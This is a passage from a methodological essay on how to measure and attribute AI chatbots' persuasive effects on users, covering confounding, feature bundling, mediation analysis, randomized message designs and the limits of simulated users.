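Suppose the belief has a probability of 30%, so the odds are 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43. A claim with a force of 0.5 and a direction of 0.8 multiplies the odds by 1.4, which raises them to 0.60, a probability of 37.5%. The network then adjusts the related beliefs.

This gives an estimated belief after every message without further questions, but the estimate's accuracy depends on the formula. When the researchers started the simulation from real participants' beliefs, its average error was 0.143, compared with about 0.145 for two simulations that used a language model without the formula. Moore and colleagues rightly consider that difference too small to be decisive. For now, people's own ratings are better evidence of what they believed during the chat.

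The study measures only the model's influence on the user, because the researchers told GPT-5 to argue solely for its assigned side and didn't record its position. Measuring influence in both directions would require letting the model change its position and rating that position at every turn.

Asking people for those ratings may change the chat as well as their later answers. Someone who has just entered 30 may defend that number in the next message. Moore and colleagues note that repeated questions can change behaviour and may encourage people to keep their answers stable. Their control group chatted about something unrelated and also answered after every message, but nine people are too few to show much about the effect of the questions.

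An experiment could measure that effect by randomly dividing users into three groups:

- **Every turn:** users give a rating after each message from the model.
- **One turn:** users give one rating during the chat, after a randomly chosen message.
- **No turn:** users give ratings only before and after the chat.

If final ratings differ between the first and third groups, the questions affected the outcome. The researcher should also compare what users wrote, since the questions could change the conversation without changing the final ratings. Data from the second group show how beliefs change on average with little interruption, but not how each user's beliefs change, which is needed to fit a lagged model.

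*Dyadic* (Markowitz, 2026) presents a platform that can ask users questions after a set number of messages and link each answer to the messages before it. By default, users have ten seconds to respond. If they don't, the platform records their last known answer, so a user who was too busy typing to respond appears to have kept the same opinion. Researchers should treat these carried-over answers as missing.

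Unlike a user, a model can be asked for a rating after each turn without affecting the rest of the conversation, because the researcher can ask in a copy of the transcript and continue the original chat without the question. Researchers should also keep the user's ratings out of the model's input unless they are studying models that receive them.

### Whether a model has a position to change

Researchers can measure changes in a model's output without settling the common objection that language models have no beliefs and so can't be persuaded. If GPT-4o produces arguments for a tax in its first message and drops most of them in its last, its output has changed, and the user has read both messages.

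Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, define a model's belief by two things that anyone can observe: how it answers a question, and which action it chooses in a task where the choice implies a view. A belief shift is a change in the probabilities of those answers or actions after the model has taken in a conversation or a text. They had models debate each other about moral dilemmas and safety questions, and recorded how often each one's responses changed:

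| | Stated answer changed | Chosen action changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% |

GPT-5's answers are more than twice as changeable as Claude Sonnet 4's, but the two models' actions are almost equally changeable. A claim that users influence one model more than another should therefore specify which output changed.

Since the definition concerns probabilities, a single answer isn't enough. Researchers can ask the model the same question on many copies of the same transcript and average the answers. If single ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of 25 has a standard error of 2. Some answers will also change when nothing has happened in between, so researchers need to know how often they do.

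The objection applies more strongly to comparisons between models and people. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, a user who moved by one point was reporting a different opinion, whereas the same move by GPT-4o meant giving up part of a role the researchers had assigned it, which its prompt allowed. These results don't show whether GPT-4o is easier to persuade than a person.

The changes in the user and the model may also last for different lengths of time. A model without memory returns to its original position in the next chat, while some of the user's shift may remain a month later. A system that keeps notes on its users might repeat a concession in later chats. Researchers can check by asking both again later, the user in a follow-up survey and the model in a new chat with its memory switched on.

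## Attributing the effect to something in the conversation

When a study shows that a model affected its users, researchers usually want to know what in the conversation caused the effect, perhaps the facts, the length of the messages or the friendly tone. Randomly assigning the model rarely answers this, because after assignment the user helps determine how long the conversation lasts, how heated it becomes and how many facts come up.

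Suppose half of the users in an invented study are curious. They ask a lot of questions, draw 30 factual claims out of the model and move 12 points towards its side. The others ask little, hear 10 claims and move 4 points. Suppose also that claims have no effect at all. Curious people are simply more open to changing their minds, and they would move 12 points whether they heard 10 claims or 30. A regression of belief shift on the number of claims gives:

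**(12 − 4) / (30 − 10) = 0.4 points per claim**

The researcher would conclude that 20 extra claims would move the quieter users another 8 points, when the extra claims would have no effect. If the study had assigned two models at random, each would have a similar share of curious users, and the comparison between models would be fair. But the same false estimate of 0.4 points per claim could still appear among the users of each model, and a larger sample would make it look more certain without correcting it.

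The bias can also go the other way, making claims look useless even if every one of them helped. A stubborn user who keeps objecting may hear 30 claims without changing their mind, while a user who is convinced by the second message may leave after hearing only 10.

### Features that come bundled

Comparing the averages of randomly assigned groups removes the problem with curious users, but a second problem remains. Here are three invented prompts, each given to a random group:

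| Prompt | Claims per conversation | Words per conversation | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 100 | 5 |
| B | 10 | 200 | 7 |
| C | 20 | 400 | 11 |

The effect rises by 0.4 points per claim, or equivalently by 2 points per 100 words. Either relationship fits the results from the three prompts perfectly, so no analysis of these data can show which feature matters. A fourth prompt with 20 claims in 200 words could separate the two, because its effect would be 11 points if only claims mattered and 7 if only words did.

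Fresh and Shin call this problem feature bundling. Let D be the feature that the researcher measures, such as the number of claims, and B everything else in the messages that affects the outcome. The difference in outcomes between messages with D = d and messages with D = d′ equals the effect of the feature plus this bias:

**bias = [mean Y(d, B) among users whose messages had D = d − mean Y(d, B) among all users] − [the same difference for d′]**

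The bias disappears if B is unrelated to D, which would require messages with many claims to match messages with few in length, confidence and how expert they sound. Randomizing whole messages doesn't guarantee this, since each message has its own B. Even an opening line the researcher wrote has this problem. Summing a feature over the conversation, for instance by counting all the insults, doesn't remove the bias either.

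### The evidence that claims persuade

The best-studied feature is the number of fact-checkable claims. In the expert-persuader study, Hackenburg and colleagues used software to extract the claims from each persuader's messages. In a linear fit across 13 conditions from the first two experiments, the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variance in how far users moved on average (R² = 0.89). The fit was as good among the human conditions alone (0.89) and the AI conditions alone (0.90). When the researchers put the numbers of claims and words into one regression, claims had the stronger association, so length is less likely to explain the whole effect.

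These are averages over randomly assigned users, so curious individuals can't have produced the pattern. But nobody randomized the number of claims. The normal AI made far more claims than the debaters, but it also wrote much longer messages and replied much faster. Fitting only the human persuaders avoids comparing people with machines, but those two experiments had only four classes of them. With four points, two unrelated quantities would fit a line this well about 6% of the time. The R² also leaves out differences between users within a condition, so it doesn't mean that claims explain 89% of why people changed their minds.

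A second analysis predicted users' final ratings from the number of claims and whether the persuader was human or an AI. The difference between AI and humans shrank to 0.9 points, or 1.4 when the analysis included an AI slowed to human speed. Neither difference was distinguishable from zero. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the number of claims may account for much of the AI's advantage.

This adjustment is weaker evidence than it looks, because the claims came after the random assignment. In another invented study, an AI moves every user 4 points further than a human does, and claims again have no effect:

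| | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Curious users | 30 claims, 12 points | 10 claims, 8 points |
| Other users | 10 claims, 8 points | 3 claims, 4 points |

Adjusting for the number of claims means that the groups randomization created are no longer comparable. A researcher who looks only at conversations with 10 claims is comparing the AI's quiet users with the human's curious ones. The AI and the human both move these users 8 points, so the AI's lead seems to vanish.

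Mediation analysis, which splits an effect into a part that passes through some intermediate step and a part that doesn't, faces the same difficulty. In its simplest form:

**total effect = direct effect + a × b**

Here a is the effect of assignment on the number of claims, and b is the effect of each claim on the user. Randomization supports the estimate of a but not the estimate of b. If one model made 10 more claims than another in the first invented study, the estimated effect through claims would be 10 × 0.4 = 4 points, even though the claims had no effect on users.

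The 19-model experiments suggest a more modest role for claims. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the number of claims explained 44% of the variability in persuasive effects across all conditions, and 75% among models that their developers had trained further. The conditions differed in the model, the prompt and the training, so the number of claims may again have been bundled with other features that affect persuasion.

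One of those conditions suggests that much of the persuasion came from something other than the number of claims. The researchers trained a reward model, a second model that scores possible replies by their predicted persuasiveness and picks the highest-scoring one. Adding it to open-source models raised their persuasive effect by 2.32 points but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. The comparison between prompts found 0.3 points per claim, so the extra claims would account for about 0.35 points. Most of the improvement probably came from something else about the chosen replies, perhaps better arguments.

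### Slowing down the AI

The expert-persuader study also randomly assigned users to the normal AI or to a slower version that took about 92 seconds to reply and averaged 55 words per message instead of 294. The slower AI made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and it moved users 4.2 points less (95% interval 2.8 to 5.5). The normal AI beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points, while the slower AI tied with them (interval −1.7 to 1.6). Conversations lasted about 6.5 turns with both versions, so the smaller effect can't be due to shorter chats.

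This is much better evidence than the correlations, because users were randomly assigned to a version. It shows that the restrictions as a whole removed the AI's advantage over the coached debaters. But the restrictions changed length, delay and the number of claims together. Waiting a minute and a half for each reply may bore people or give them time to think of objections. Shorter messages also leave less room to explain a claim.

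The number of claims alone doesn't explain the tie very well. Coaching had raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies they made only about 4.6 per conversation. The slowed AI made more than twice as many and did no better. If the drop from 37 claims to 12 caused the whole 4.2-point loss, and each halving of the claims lowers the effect by the same amount, then going from 12 claims to 4.6 should lower it by another 3.6 points. The debaters may have chosen better claims or had some other strength that made up for having fewer. Or length and delay may matter more than the claim-count explanation allows, since the slowed AI and the debaters were closely matched on both.

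In ratings users gave after the conversation, slowing the AI lowered scores for its arguments and for how much users had learned by about 11.8 points on a 100-point scale, but lowered scores for enjoyment and feeling understood by only 6 to 7 points. Hackenburg and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the restrictions mainly affected information. However, people who have changed their minds may look back on the arguments more favourably. In the donation experiment, Claude had instructions to use one strategy, giving facts about what donations achieve, yet users rated it above the canvassers on all 14 questions about seven different strategies. The researchers note that this may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced.

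The method of shortening messages adds a smaller complication. The models followed word limits only loosely, so the researchers reset the limit each day:

**new limit = (target − share collected × average so far) / (1 − share collected)**

If the target is 51 words and the first 40% of the sample averages 60, the new limit is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words. This brings the overall average close to the target, but the AI's instructions then depend on the day, so the 4.2 points are an average over several slightly different policies.

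A follow-up could separate the effect of delay from that of length by using four versions of the AI, with replies that are fast and long, fast and short, slow and long, or slow and short. Separating the effect of length from that of the claims is harder, because the researcher has to control what the messages contain.

### Removing the facts

Another approach is to remove one ingredient at a time. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, did this with conversations that debunk conspiracy theories. In their first experiment, with 1,290 Americans, the standard version of GPT-4 lowered belief by 10.9 points. Other users were randomly assigned to versions with one change. Three of them changed what the AI wrote:

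| Version | Instruction to the AI | Extra fall in belief compared with the standard version (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No Facts | Persuade without evidence or reasoning | −7.2 (−11.4 to −2.8) |
| Concise | Keep replies as short as possible while still persuading | 2.7 (−1.5 to 6.9) |
| Just-the-Facts | Inform the user instead of persuading | 0.6 (−3.7 to 4.9) |

Only the No Facts version was clearly worse. The Concise version halved the number of words per conversation, from 1,226 to 588, and cut claims from 26.2 to 17.7, without detectably reducing the effect. At 0.3 points per claim, losing 8.5 claims should have reduced it by about 2.6 points, which is outside the interval. Claims beyond a certain number may add little, or the AI may have dropped its weakest ones. A small reduction is still possible, because the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 to 7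 points, more than half of the standard effect.

The No Facts version doesn't isolate the effect of facts either. Specific factual claims fell from about 13 per conversation in the other versions to 0.7, but the AI used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling instead. In 91% of its first messages, it asked users to think about the people affected by the events, such as the victims of 9/11. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt removed several features at once, including facts, sources and precision. The prompt also told the AI not to reason with users. The result strongly supports the claim that evidence and argument together matter, but not that facts matter on their own.

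The researchers then used a mediation analysis to divide up the effect. A language model rated each of the AI's messages on 16 persuasion strategies. The researchers combined these strategies into five groups and analysed only the ratings of the first message. Belief fell more when that message contained more facts and evidence, and also when it cited more sources and experts. Rapport, stories and appeals to empathy had no clear association with belief change. Limiting the analysis to the first message was sensible, because users had less chance to influence it than later ones. But the first message still responded to what users had written about their belief, and people who give specific reasons may both receive more specific rebuttals and be easier to persuade.

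The estimates seem too large. The No Facts version's lack of facts and evidence is estimated to account for an 11.1-point loss, or 69% of the loss through all five groups. That implies a total loss of about 16 points, but the version was only about 7 points worse than the standard one. For both figures to be right, the No Facts prompt must have had some other benefit worth about 9 points. The analysis more likely overstates the effect of the strategies, either because users differ or because the relationship isn't linear.

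### Changing minds and prompting action

What works in a conversation also depends on the outcome. The petition experiments randomly assigned persuasion prompts, including one that told the AI to give information about the issue. Hackenburg and colleagues found that this prompt was good at changing attitudes but had no advantage in getting signatures:

| | Information prompt | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
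| Support for the petition, first experiment (standard deviations) | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Signatures, first experiment (percentage points) | 12 | 13 |
| Signatures, second experiment (percentage points) | 16 | 20 |

In the second experiment, the information prompt produced the fewest extra signatures of the eight strategies, while a prompt that let the AI combine all the strategies produced the most, at 23.7 points.

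Across the 15 conditions in the first experiment, how much users said they had learned also correlated more strongly with the effect on support (0.87) than with the effect on signatures (−0.15). With only 15 conditions, the second correlation is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about −0.6 to 0.4, but it is clearly lower than the first.

One reason may be that different people responded. Attitudes changed mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, whereas the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. Supporters may need a reason to act now more than another fact about the issue. Claims that information drives AI persuasion should therefore specify whether "persuasion" means agreement or action. Information can still prompt action, since the information prompt produced more signatures than an unrelated chat did.

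### Randomizing more of the conversation

The most direct remedy is to randomize the model's next message at a chosen turn. Even if two users' conversations differ greatly by turn three, each user then gets a randomly assigned version of the message. Fresh and Shin compare this to medical trials that randomize patients again at successive stages of treatment.

The result applies only to conversations that reach the chosen turn, and it depends on how those conversations have gone so far. Suppose an insult from the model lowers trust by 6 points in friendly conversations, by 2 in tense ones and not at all in hostile ones. If 50% of conversations are friendly, 30% tense and 20% hostile, the average effect is −3.6 points. If 20% are friendly, 30% tense and 50% hostile, it is −1.8. Researchers should report the effect for each kind of conversation, classified by what happened before the randomized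 message. Randomizing the message also doesn't separate the effects of its different features, so apart from the feature being studied, the versions must be alike in every way that matters.

A stricter remedy limits both sides to set messages. If the user picks from three replies and the model from two messages at each turn, two turns produce only 6 × 6 = 36 possible conversations. With 7,200 users, each conversation would have 200 on average, enough to compare people with identical histories. But the conversations are less realistic. A user whose real objection isn't among the replies has to choose a different one, and the replies may suggest objections the user had never considered. Fresh and Shin question whether such an exchange is still a conversation in the usual sense.

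Researchers can also restrict the number of messages. In the second debunking experiment, some users read a single AI message tailored to their belief. This lowered their belief an estimated 79% as much as a full conversation did (interval 58% to 101%). With only one message, users can't draw out more claims by asking questions, but researchers also can't tell what a longer conversation would have added for a particular user.

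The third remedy keeps the conversation free and uses assignment as an instrument, a source of random variation in the feature of interest. The calculation is:

**effect per claim = effect of assignment on belief / effect of assignment on the number of claims**

In the first invented study, suppose a prompt tells the model to volunteer facts. Quiet users hear 30 claims instead of 10, while curious users still hear 30. The average number of claims rises from 20 to 30, but the average shift stays at 8 points because claims have no effect. Dividing the change in shift by the change in claims gives 0 / 10 = 0, which is correct, whereas the regression gave 0.4.

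If claims did have an effect, this method would estimate it only for the quiet users, since the prompt didn't change how many claims the curious ones heard. The method also assumes that the prompt affects belief only through claims. Suppose the prompt also makes the model sound more confident, and the added confidence moves quiet users 2 points further. The average shift across all users then rises by 1 point, and the calculation gives an incorrect effect of 0.1 points per claim.

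The prompt also must not raise the number of claims for some users while reducing it for others, which might happen if a stream of facts makes some people leave early. And it has to change the feature substantially. In the 19-model experiments, telling a Llama model to use fabricated information raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The instruction made no significant difference to persuasion, but the change in accuracy was too small to provide much evidence about whether accuracy matters.

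Applying the calculation to the randomized comparisons above gives very different answers:

| More claims compared with fewer | Extra claims | Extra effect in points | Points per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal AI and slowed AI | 25 | 4.2 | 0.17 |
| Standard debunking and No Facts | about 19 | 7.2 | 0.38 |
| Standard debunking and Concise | 8.5 | −2.7 | −0.32 |
| Open-source models with and without the reward model | 1.15 | 2.3 | 2.0 |

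The studies counted claims in different ways and covered different topics, so the figures needn't match exactly. Given the uncertainty, the first three are compatible with about 0.17 points per claim. The last is about 12 times as high, which suggests the reward model persuaded people mainly through something other than extra claims.

### An experiment on the number of claims

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether six claims in the model's third message persuade more than three. Varying the number of claims and the length separately requires four versions of the message:

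| | 90 words | 180 words |
|---|---|---|
| 3 claims | 30 words per claim | 60 words per claim |
| 6 claims | 15 words per claim | 30 words per claim |

Before the study, the researcher collects a pool of accurate claims about the issue. When a user reaches the third turn, software draws six at random from that pool and picks three of them for the shorter lists. The model then writes all four versions, each responding to the conversation so far. A program checks their length, tone and number of claims, and requests a rewrite if any version fails. Once all four pass, the software randomly chooses which one the user sees. Every user waits the same amount of time for the reply. Because the random choice comes last, a conversation that is hard to write for can't end up in one group more often than another.

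Comparing the rows shows the effect of making more claims at the same length, but each claim then gets less explanation. Comparing 3 claims in 90 words with 6 in 180 keeps the explanation per claim the same but doubles the length. No comparison changes only the number of claims, so the researcher has to decide in advance which of these effects to study.

A single message probably has a small effect. At 0.3 points per claim, three extra claims would add 0.9 points. If the shifts among users of the same model have a standard deviation of about 20 points, as in the earlier invented example, a study needs about 15,000 users for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If each user instead gets the same version at five turns in a row, the difference grows to 15 claims and perhaps 4.5 points, and about 600 users are enough. The smaller study measures the effect of a rule for writing messages,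 including how users respond to it along the way, so it can't isolate the effect of one message.

The same design could show why extra claims help, if they do. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that each claim may add a little, that more claims may raise the chance of including the one that matters to the user, or that a long list may make a case look strong. A fifth version with three relevant claims and three true but trivial ones would test the third explanation. If it is right, the trivial claims should help about as much as extra relevant ones. Researchers could test the second explanation by asking users before the chat to mark the considerations that matter most to them. Because the software picks the claims at random, chance decides whether the first three include one of those considerations. If the second explanation is right, the other three claims should help mainly when the first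 three don't include one.

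## Using simulated users

A study that needs 15,000 users, like the one on the claims in a single message, is beyond most research budgets. Some researchers therefore use a simulator, a language model that plays the user. They describe a person to it, have it chat with the model they are studying, and ask it for ratings before and after. A simulated user can talk with every model as often as the researcher likes, with no memory of earlier conversations. Filling the full grid of Ana, Ben, P and Q, which is impossible in a study of people, then takes only computing time.

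Simulated users make even the pairing variance easy to estimate. With the invented variances used earlier, estimating a pairing variance of 16 with a standard error of 8 took about 10,000 people. If 200 simulated users with the same variances each talk with eight models five times, for 8,000 conversations in total, the standard error is about 3. But this estimate describes the simulated users, and it applies to people only if simulated users shift, and differ from one another, as people do.

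### Models on both sides of the conversation

*Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) used a grid like this to study when users treat an AI assistant as having a mind, for instance by asking what it thinks. Each simulated user had a basic persona, either alone or with one of 13 added characteristics, such as extraversion or attachment anxiety (a fear of being abandoned). The outcome was the share of the user's messages that attributed a mind to the assistant, so the study did not measure whether beliefs shifted.

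Five models could play the user and four could play the assistant, which makes 20 combinations. The researchers left out the four that paired a model with itself. They dropped three more because a length limit had cut off most of the messages from one simulator, Gemini 3.8 Flash. That left 13 combinations and 21,840 conversations to analyze.

Yan and colleagues first estimated the effect of each characteristic within each combination, then averaged the 13 estimates using these weights:

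**weight = 1 / (squared standard error + variance of the true effect between combinations)**

Adding the variance between combinations to each squared standard error before taking the inverse stops a few precise estimates from dominating. If that variance is 100, estimates with squared standard errors of 4 and 16 get weights of 1/104 and 1/116, which are nearly equal.

On average, attachment anxiety raised the share of messages that attributed a mind to the assistant by 13.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 8.0 to 18.7. But the effect depended heavily on which model played the user:

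| Simulator | Effect of attachment anxiety | Effect of extraversion | Messages attributing a mind, all conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 24.0 | 19.2 | 33.2% |
| OSim-8B | 18.2 | 22.6 | 52.9% |
| GPT-6-luna | 8.7 | 3.1 | 17.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.6 | 0.6 | 25.3% |

To check whether such differences could be due to chance, the researchers put all the conversations into one regression and let each characteristic's effect vary by simulator. They then tested whether each effect could be equal across the four simulators. After correcting for multiple tests, they found significant differences for seven of the 13 characteristics.

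The interval of 8.0 to 18.7 is too narrow for a claim about simulators in general, because the 13 combinations contain only four simulators. If the four effects of attachment anxiety in the table are treated as a sample of four, the average is 13 points and the interval is about −3 to 29. Yan and colleagues also calculated the range in which the effect in a new combination would probably fall, and it too included zero.

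The 24.0 and the 1.6 reflect how differently two models act out the same short description, and neither measures how anxious people behave. In measures of wording, the effects of user characteristics varied across combinations of simulator and assistant. The choice of simulator explained 82% of this variation and the choice of assistant explained 12%. The 82% also reflects differences between simulators rather than between people, so it isn't evidence that users matter more than models.

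Some of the effects may not reflect the characteristic described. Describing the user as having little experience with AI raised mind attribution by 4.9 points, and describing the user as having a lot raised it by 3.6, so mentioning AI experience at all may have mattered more than the amount. Yan and colleagues sensibly present their results as hypotheses to test on people.

### Real people and their simulated counterparts

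Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, compared simulated users with real ones by trying to encourage environmentally friendly behaviour in three groups: real Americans, simulations based on those people, and invented personas. Participants either read a text or chatted with a standard or personalized chatbot for up to five rounds.

The abstract gives a total of 3,200 participants, but its three groups of 1,200 add up to 3,600. After exclusions, there were 1,129 real people, 1,129 simulations and 1,200 invented personas, or 3,458 in all. The main regressions seem to have used slightly fewer, since their degrees of freedom imply 3,398. These discrepancies are too small to explain the differences between the groups. Here are the average changes with the standard chatbot, as a percentage of each scale's maximum:

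| | Real people | Simulations of them | Invented personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for climate policy | 1.4 | 5.0 | 10.1 |
| Intention to act sustainably | 0.7 | 10.7 | 18.7 |
| Reported use of single-use plastic | 0.1 | −20.9 | −16.6 |

Real people barely changed, while both simulated groups shifted significantly. The problem is clearest in the last row, because a short chat can't change how much plastic someone has been using. Real people gave almost the same answer both times, but the simulated users reported using much less, which Doudkin and colleagues interpret as a bias towards socially desirable answers.

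The study also shows the risk of using simulated users to choose what to test. The researchers used 15,000 simulated conversations to pick four of seven persuasion strategies, but those four had little effect on people. The researchers didn't test the other three on people, so those might have done no better.

It is also unclear whether the simulations ranked the four strategies wrongly. For changes in reported plastic use, the correlation between invented personas and real people was −0.97, but this was calculated across only four strategies, and the changes among real people were so small that their order may be mostly noise.

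### Errors to expect

Simulated users are often too easy to persuade, but better information can reduce the error. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), 391 British people rated their views before and after reading Reddit comments, and six simulators played each person. Five of the six showed no significant bias in the average final rating when given each person's real first rating, but all six got the final ratings wrong on average when they had to infer the first rating from the person's traits.

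Simulated users can match people on average and still behave differently. The simulated users changed their ratings more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. In a conversation, a simulator may also object at the wrong moments, which changes what the model says next. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) found that real users pushed back 20.5% of the time after an assistant challenged their position and 8.2% of the time after it endorsed it. One GPT-based simulator pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. Three other simulators responded to challenges and endorsements much more like real users, so researchers need to check each simulator separately.

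Simulated users also tend to be too similar to one another. *PRISM-X* had GPT-4o play each of its 530 participants and reports that these simulated users were far more alike than the real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on customer-service tasks and found the simulators too cooperative and too uniform in style.

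If simulated users vary less than real ones, models will seem to matter more than they do. In the earlier invented example, users, models and pairings had variances of 60, 4 and 16, so models accounted for 5% of the non-noise variance. If a simulator halves the standard deviation between users and changes nothing else, the users' variance falls to 15 and the models' share rises to 11%.

Giving simulated users personas can lead researchers to overestimate the user's influence. Cohen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions*, compared 2,000 simulated conversations with a parallel study of 290 people. In the simulated job negotiations, the user's personality had the strongest effects, whereas with people the AI's traits did, especially whether it showed its reasoning.

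Part of that difference may come from the study's design. Half of the simulated users were low in agreeableness, compared with 25 of the 290 people. Even if agreeableness had the same effect in both groups, it would explain about three times as much variance among the simulated users.

A third error arises when the simulator and the assistant share training. Suppose assistant A really moves users 4 points further than assistant B, but simulated users move an extra 2 points when the same model plays both sides:

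| | Assistant A | Assistant B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users played by A | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Users played by B | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Users played by C, unrelated to both | 9 | 5 | 4 |

The first two rows look like an interaction effect, as if A suited some kinds of user better than others. Removing the conversations in which a model talks with itself doesn't fix the comparison, because the remaining scores, 8 and 6, come from different simulators. A simulator unrelated to either model gives the correct lead. One of Yan and colleagues' simulators, OSim-8B, never played the assistant, but two of their 13 combinations still paired one GPT-6 model with another.

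Some evidence suggests that shared training matters, although it doesn't come from studies of persuasion. *Claw-Eval* (2026) tested three AI agents on tasks in which another model played both the user and the judge. When GPT-5.4 replaced Claude in both roles, GPT-5.4's own score fell by 13.1 points, while the other two agents lost 25.0 on average. When Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Claude, Gemini's own score fell by 7.9 points, while the others lost 5.2 each. Shared training therefore seemed to help one model and slightly hurt another, but both roles changed at once, so it is impossible to tell whether the simulated user or the judge was responsible.

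Studies of judges alone find a similar bias. In *GAUGE* (2026), a Claude judge rated Claude agents 0.75 points higher on a seven-point scale than a GPT judge did, after adjusting for how the two judges rated other agents. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that Claude and GPT judges tended to give higher scores to models from their own family.

### Checking simulated users against real ones

To find out which results from a simulator they can trust, researchers can run part of the study with real people:

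1. Have each real user talk with at least two of the models, and include the same control condition as in the simulation.
2. Simulate each of these people, using only what was known before their conversations, including their first rating. Keep the models, prompts and stopping rules the same.
3. Use several simulators that are unrelated to the models in the study.
4. Decide in advance how large an error would be acceptable for each comparison.

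Simulators could agree closely with one another and still all be wrong, so their agreement can't replace a comparison with real users. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) compared six simulators with real survey answers from 12 countries and found that 58% of the variance in their errors was common to all six.

A nonsignificant difference from real users isn't enough either, because a small study may miss a large error. Zerhoudi's rule is to accept a simulated result only if:

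**|simulated − real| + 1.96 × standard error ≤ acceptable error**

Suppose the acceptable error is 2 points and the simulated effect is 1 point too high. If the standard error is 0.4, the 1-point error plus about two standard errors is 1.8, so the simulation passes. If the standard error is 1, the sum is almost 3, and the researcher needs more data to decide.

Four comparisons cover most of what a persuasion study would use simulated users for:

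- **Average effect:** compare the difference between the persuasive and control conversations, since simulated users may also shift in the control group.
- **Spread between users:** compare the user variance and not just the total variance, because the simulator may have too much noise and too little difference between users.
- **Ranking of models:** compare the gaps between models as well as their order.
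- **Moderators:** check whether the same characteristics predict larger effects, and by how much.

A simulator can fail one of these tests and still be useful:

| Failed comparison | Piloting | Screening models | Debugging an analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect | Yes, but not for choosing the sample size | Yes, if the ranking passed | Yes |
| Spread between users | Yes, but not for choosing the sample size | Yes, if the ranking passed | Yes |
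| Ranking of models | Yes | No | Yes |
| Moderators | Yes, but not for choosing which traits to measure | Only for users as a whole, not for particular groups | Yes |

Simulated users are useful for piloting a study even when they behave unrealistically, because they can reveal a confusing instruction or a chatbot that ignores its prompt. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) found that simulated participants exaggerated their edits, but the simulation still helped the researchers prepare the experiment with people.

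For debugging, researchers need data in the right format that includes problems such as conversations that end early. To check that a regression recovers the correct variance components, though, it's better to generate numbers directly from the regression equation, because the researcher then knows the true values.

Screening can still work when the simulated average is wrong, because an error that is the same for every model cancels in comparisons between models. In Zerhoudi's data, about 38% of the error variance was common to all simulators and countries, so it cancelled in comparisons between countries. The rest did not cancel, and 64% of the comparisons with a clear verdict were still off by more than 10 percentage points.

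The evidence is more encouraging for comparing models. The simulated users in *PRISM-X* predicted individual judgements poorly, but they ranked four models in the same overall order of preference as real users did. However, four models have only 24 possible orders, so a correct ranking could occasionally occur by chance, and a model that people prefer isn't necessarily more persuasive.

The overall result may also hide errors for particular groups. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users worked least well as substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

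Researchers should also judge a simulator's predictions against how consistent people are between conversations, rather than against perfect accuracy. In the invented example, even if a simulator captured each user's persuadability exactly, its predictions would correlate at only about 0.39 with users' shifts in a single real conversation, because most of the variance in those shifts is noise. A second conversation with the same people shows how much of that variance is predictable.

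The pairing variance is one of the main reasons to use simulated users, but it is also the hardest result to check, because even 2,000 real users give only a very rough estimate of it. It is more practical to use the simulated grid to find one large, specific interaction, such as a model that does unusually well with people who know little about the issue, and then test that interaction on real users.

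## Carrying results over to everyday use

In a typical experiment on AI persuasion, the researcher pays people to talk with a chatbot and chooses the topic and the model. Outside the experiment, who people are affects whether they talk to a chatbot, about what, with which model and for how long. Someone who follows politics closely is more likely to ask a chatbot about a new tax, and may also be harder to persuade. Randomization spreads such people evenly across the experiment's groups, but in everyday use they are much more common in some conversations than in others, so the user's influence is again mixed with the model's.

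The reach of a conversation matters as much as its strength:

**shift in the population's average = share of people reached × average effect on those people**

Suppose a persuasive chat moves opinion by 10 points in an experiment, and 2% of a chatbot's users ever have such a chat. If those users respond like the participants, the average across all users moves by 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 points. But they may not respond like the participants:

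| Who has the chat | Share of users | Effect on them | Shift in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, as in the experiment | 100% | 10 | 10 |
| A random 2% | 2% | 10 | 0.2 |
| People with firm political views | 2% | 4 | 0.08 |
| Undecided people looking for advice | 2% | 15 | 0.3 |

The experiment provides only the first row. To fill in the others, we need data on who talks about politics with a chatbot and an estimate of the effect on those people in particular.

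Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that persuading people is the easy part and that getting their attention is much harder. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and argues that the persuasion found in studies hasn't carried over to the real world, because nobody has seen it working there. That is a good argument against very large effects but a weak one against small ones. Pollsters could miss a shift of 0.2 points, because if opinions have a standard deviation of 30 points, two polls would need about 350,000 people each for an 80% chance of detecting it.

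### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

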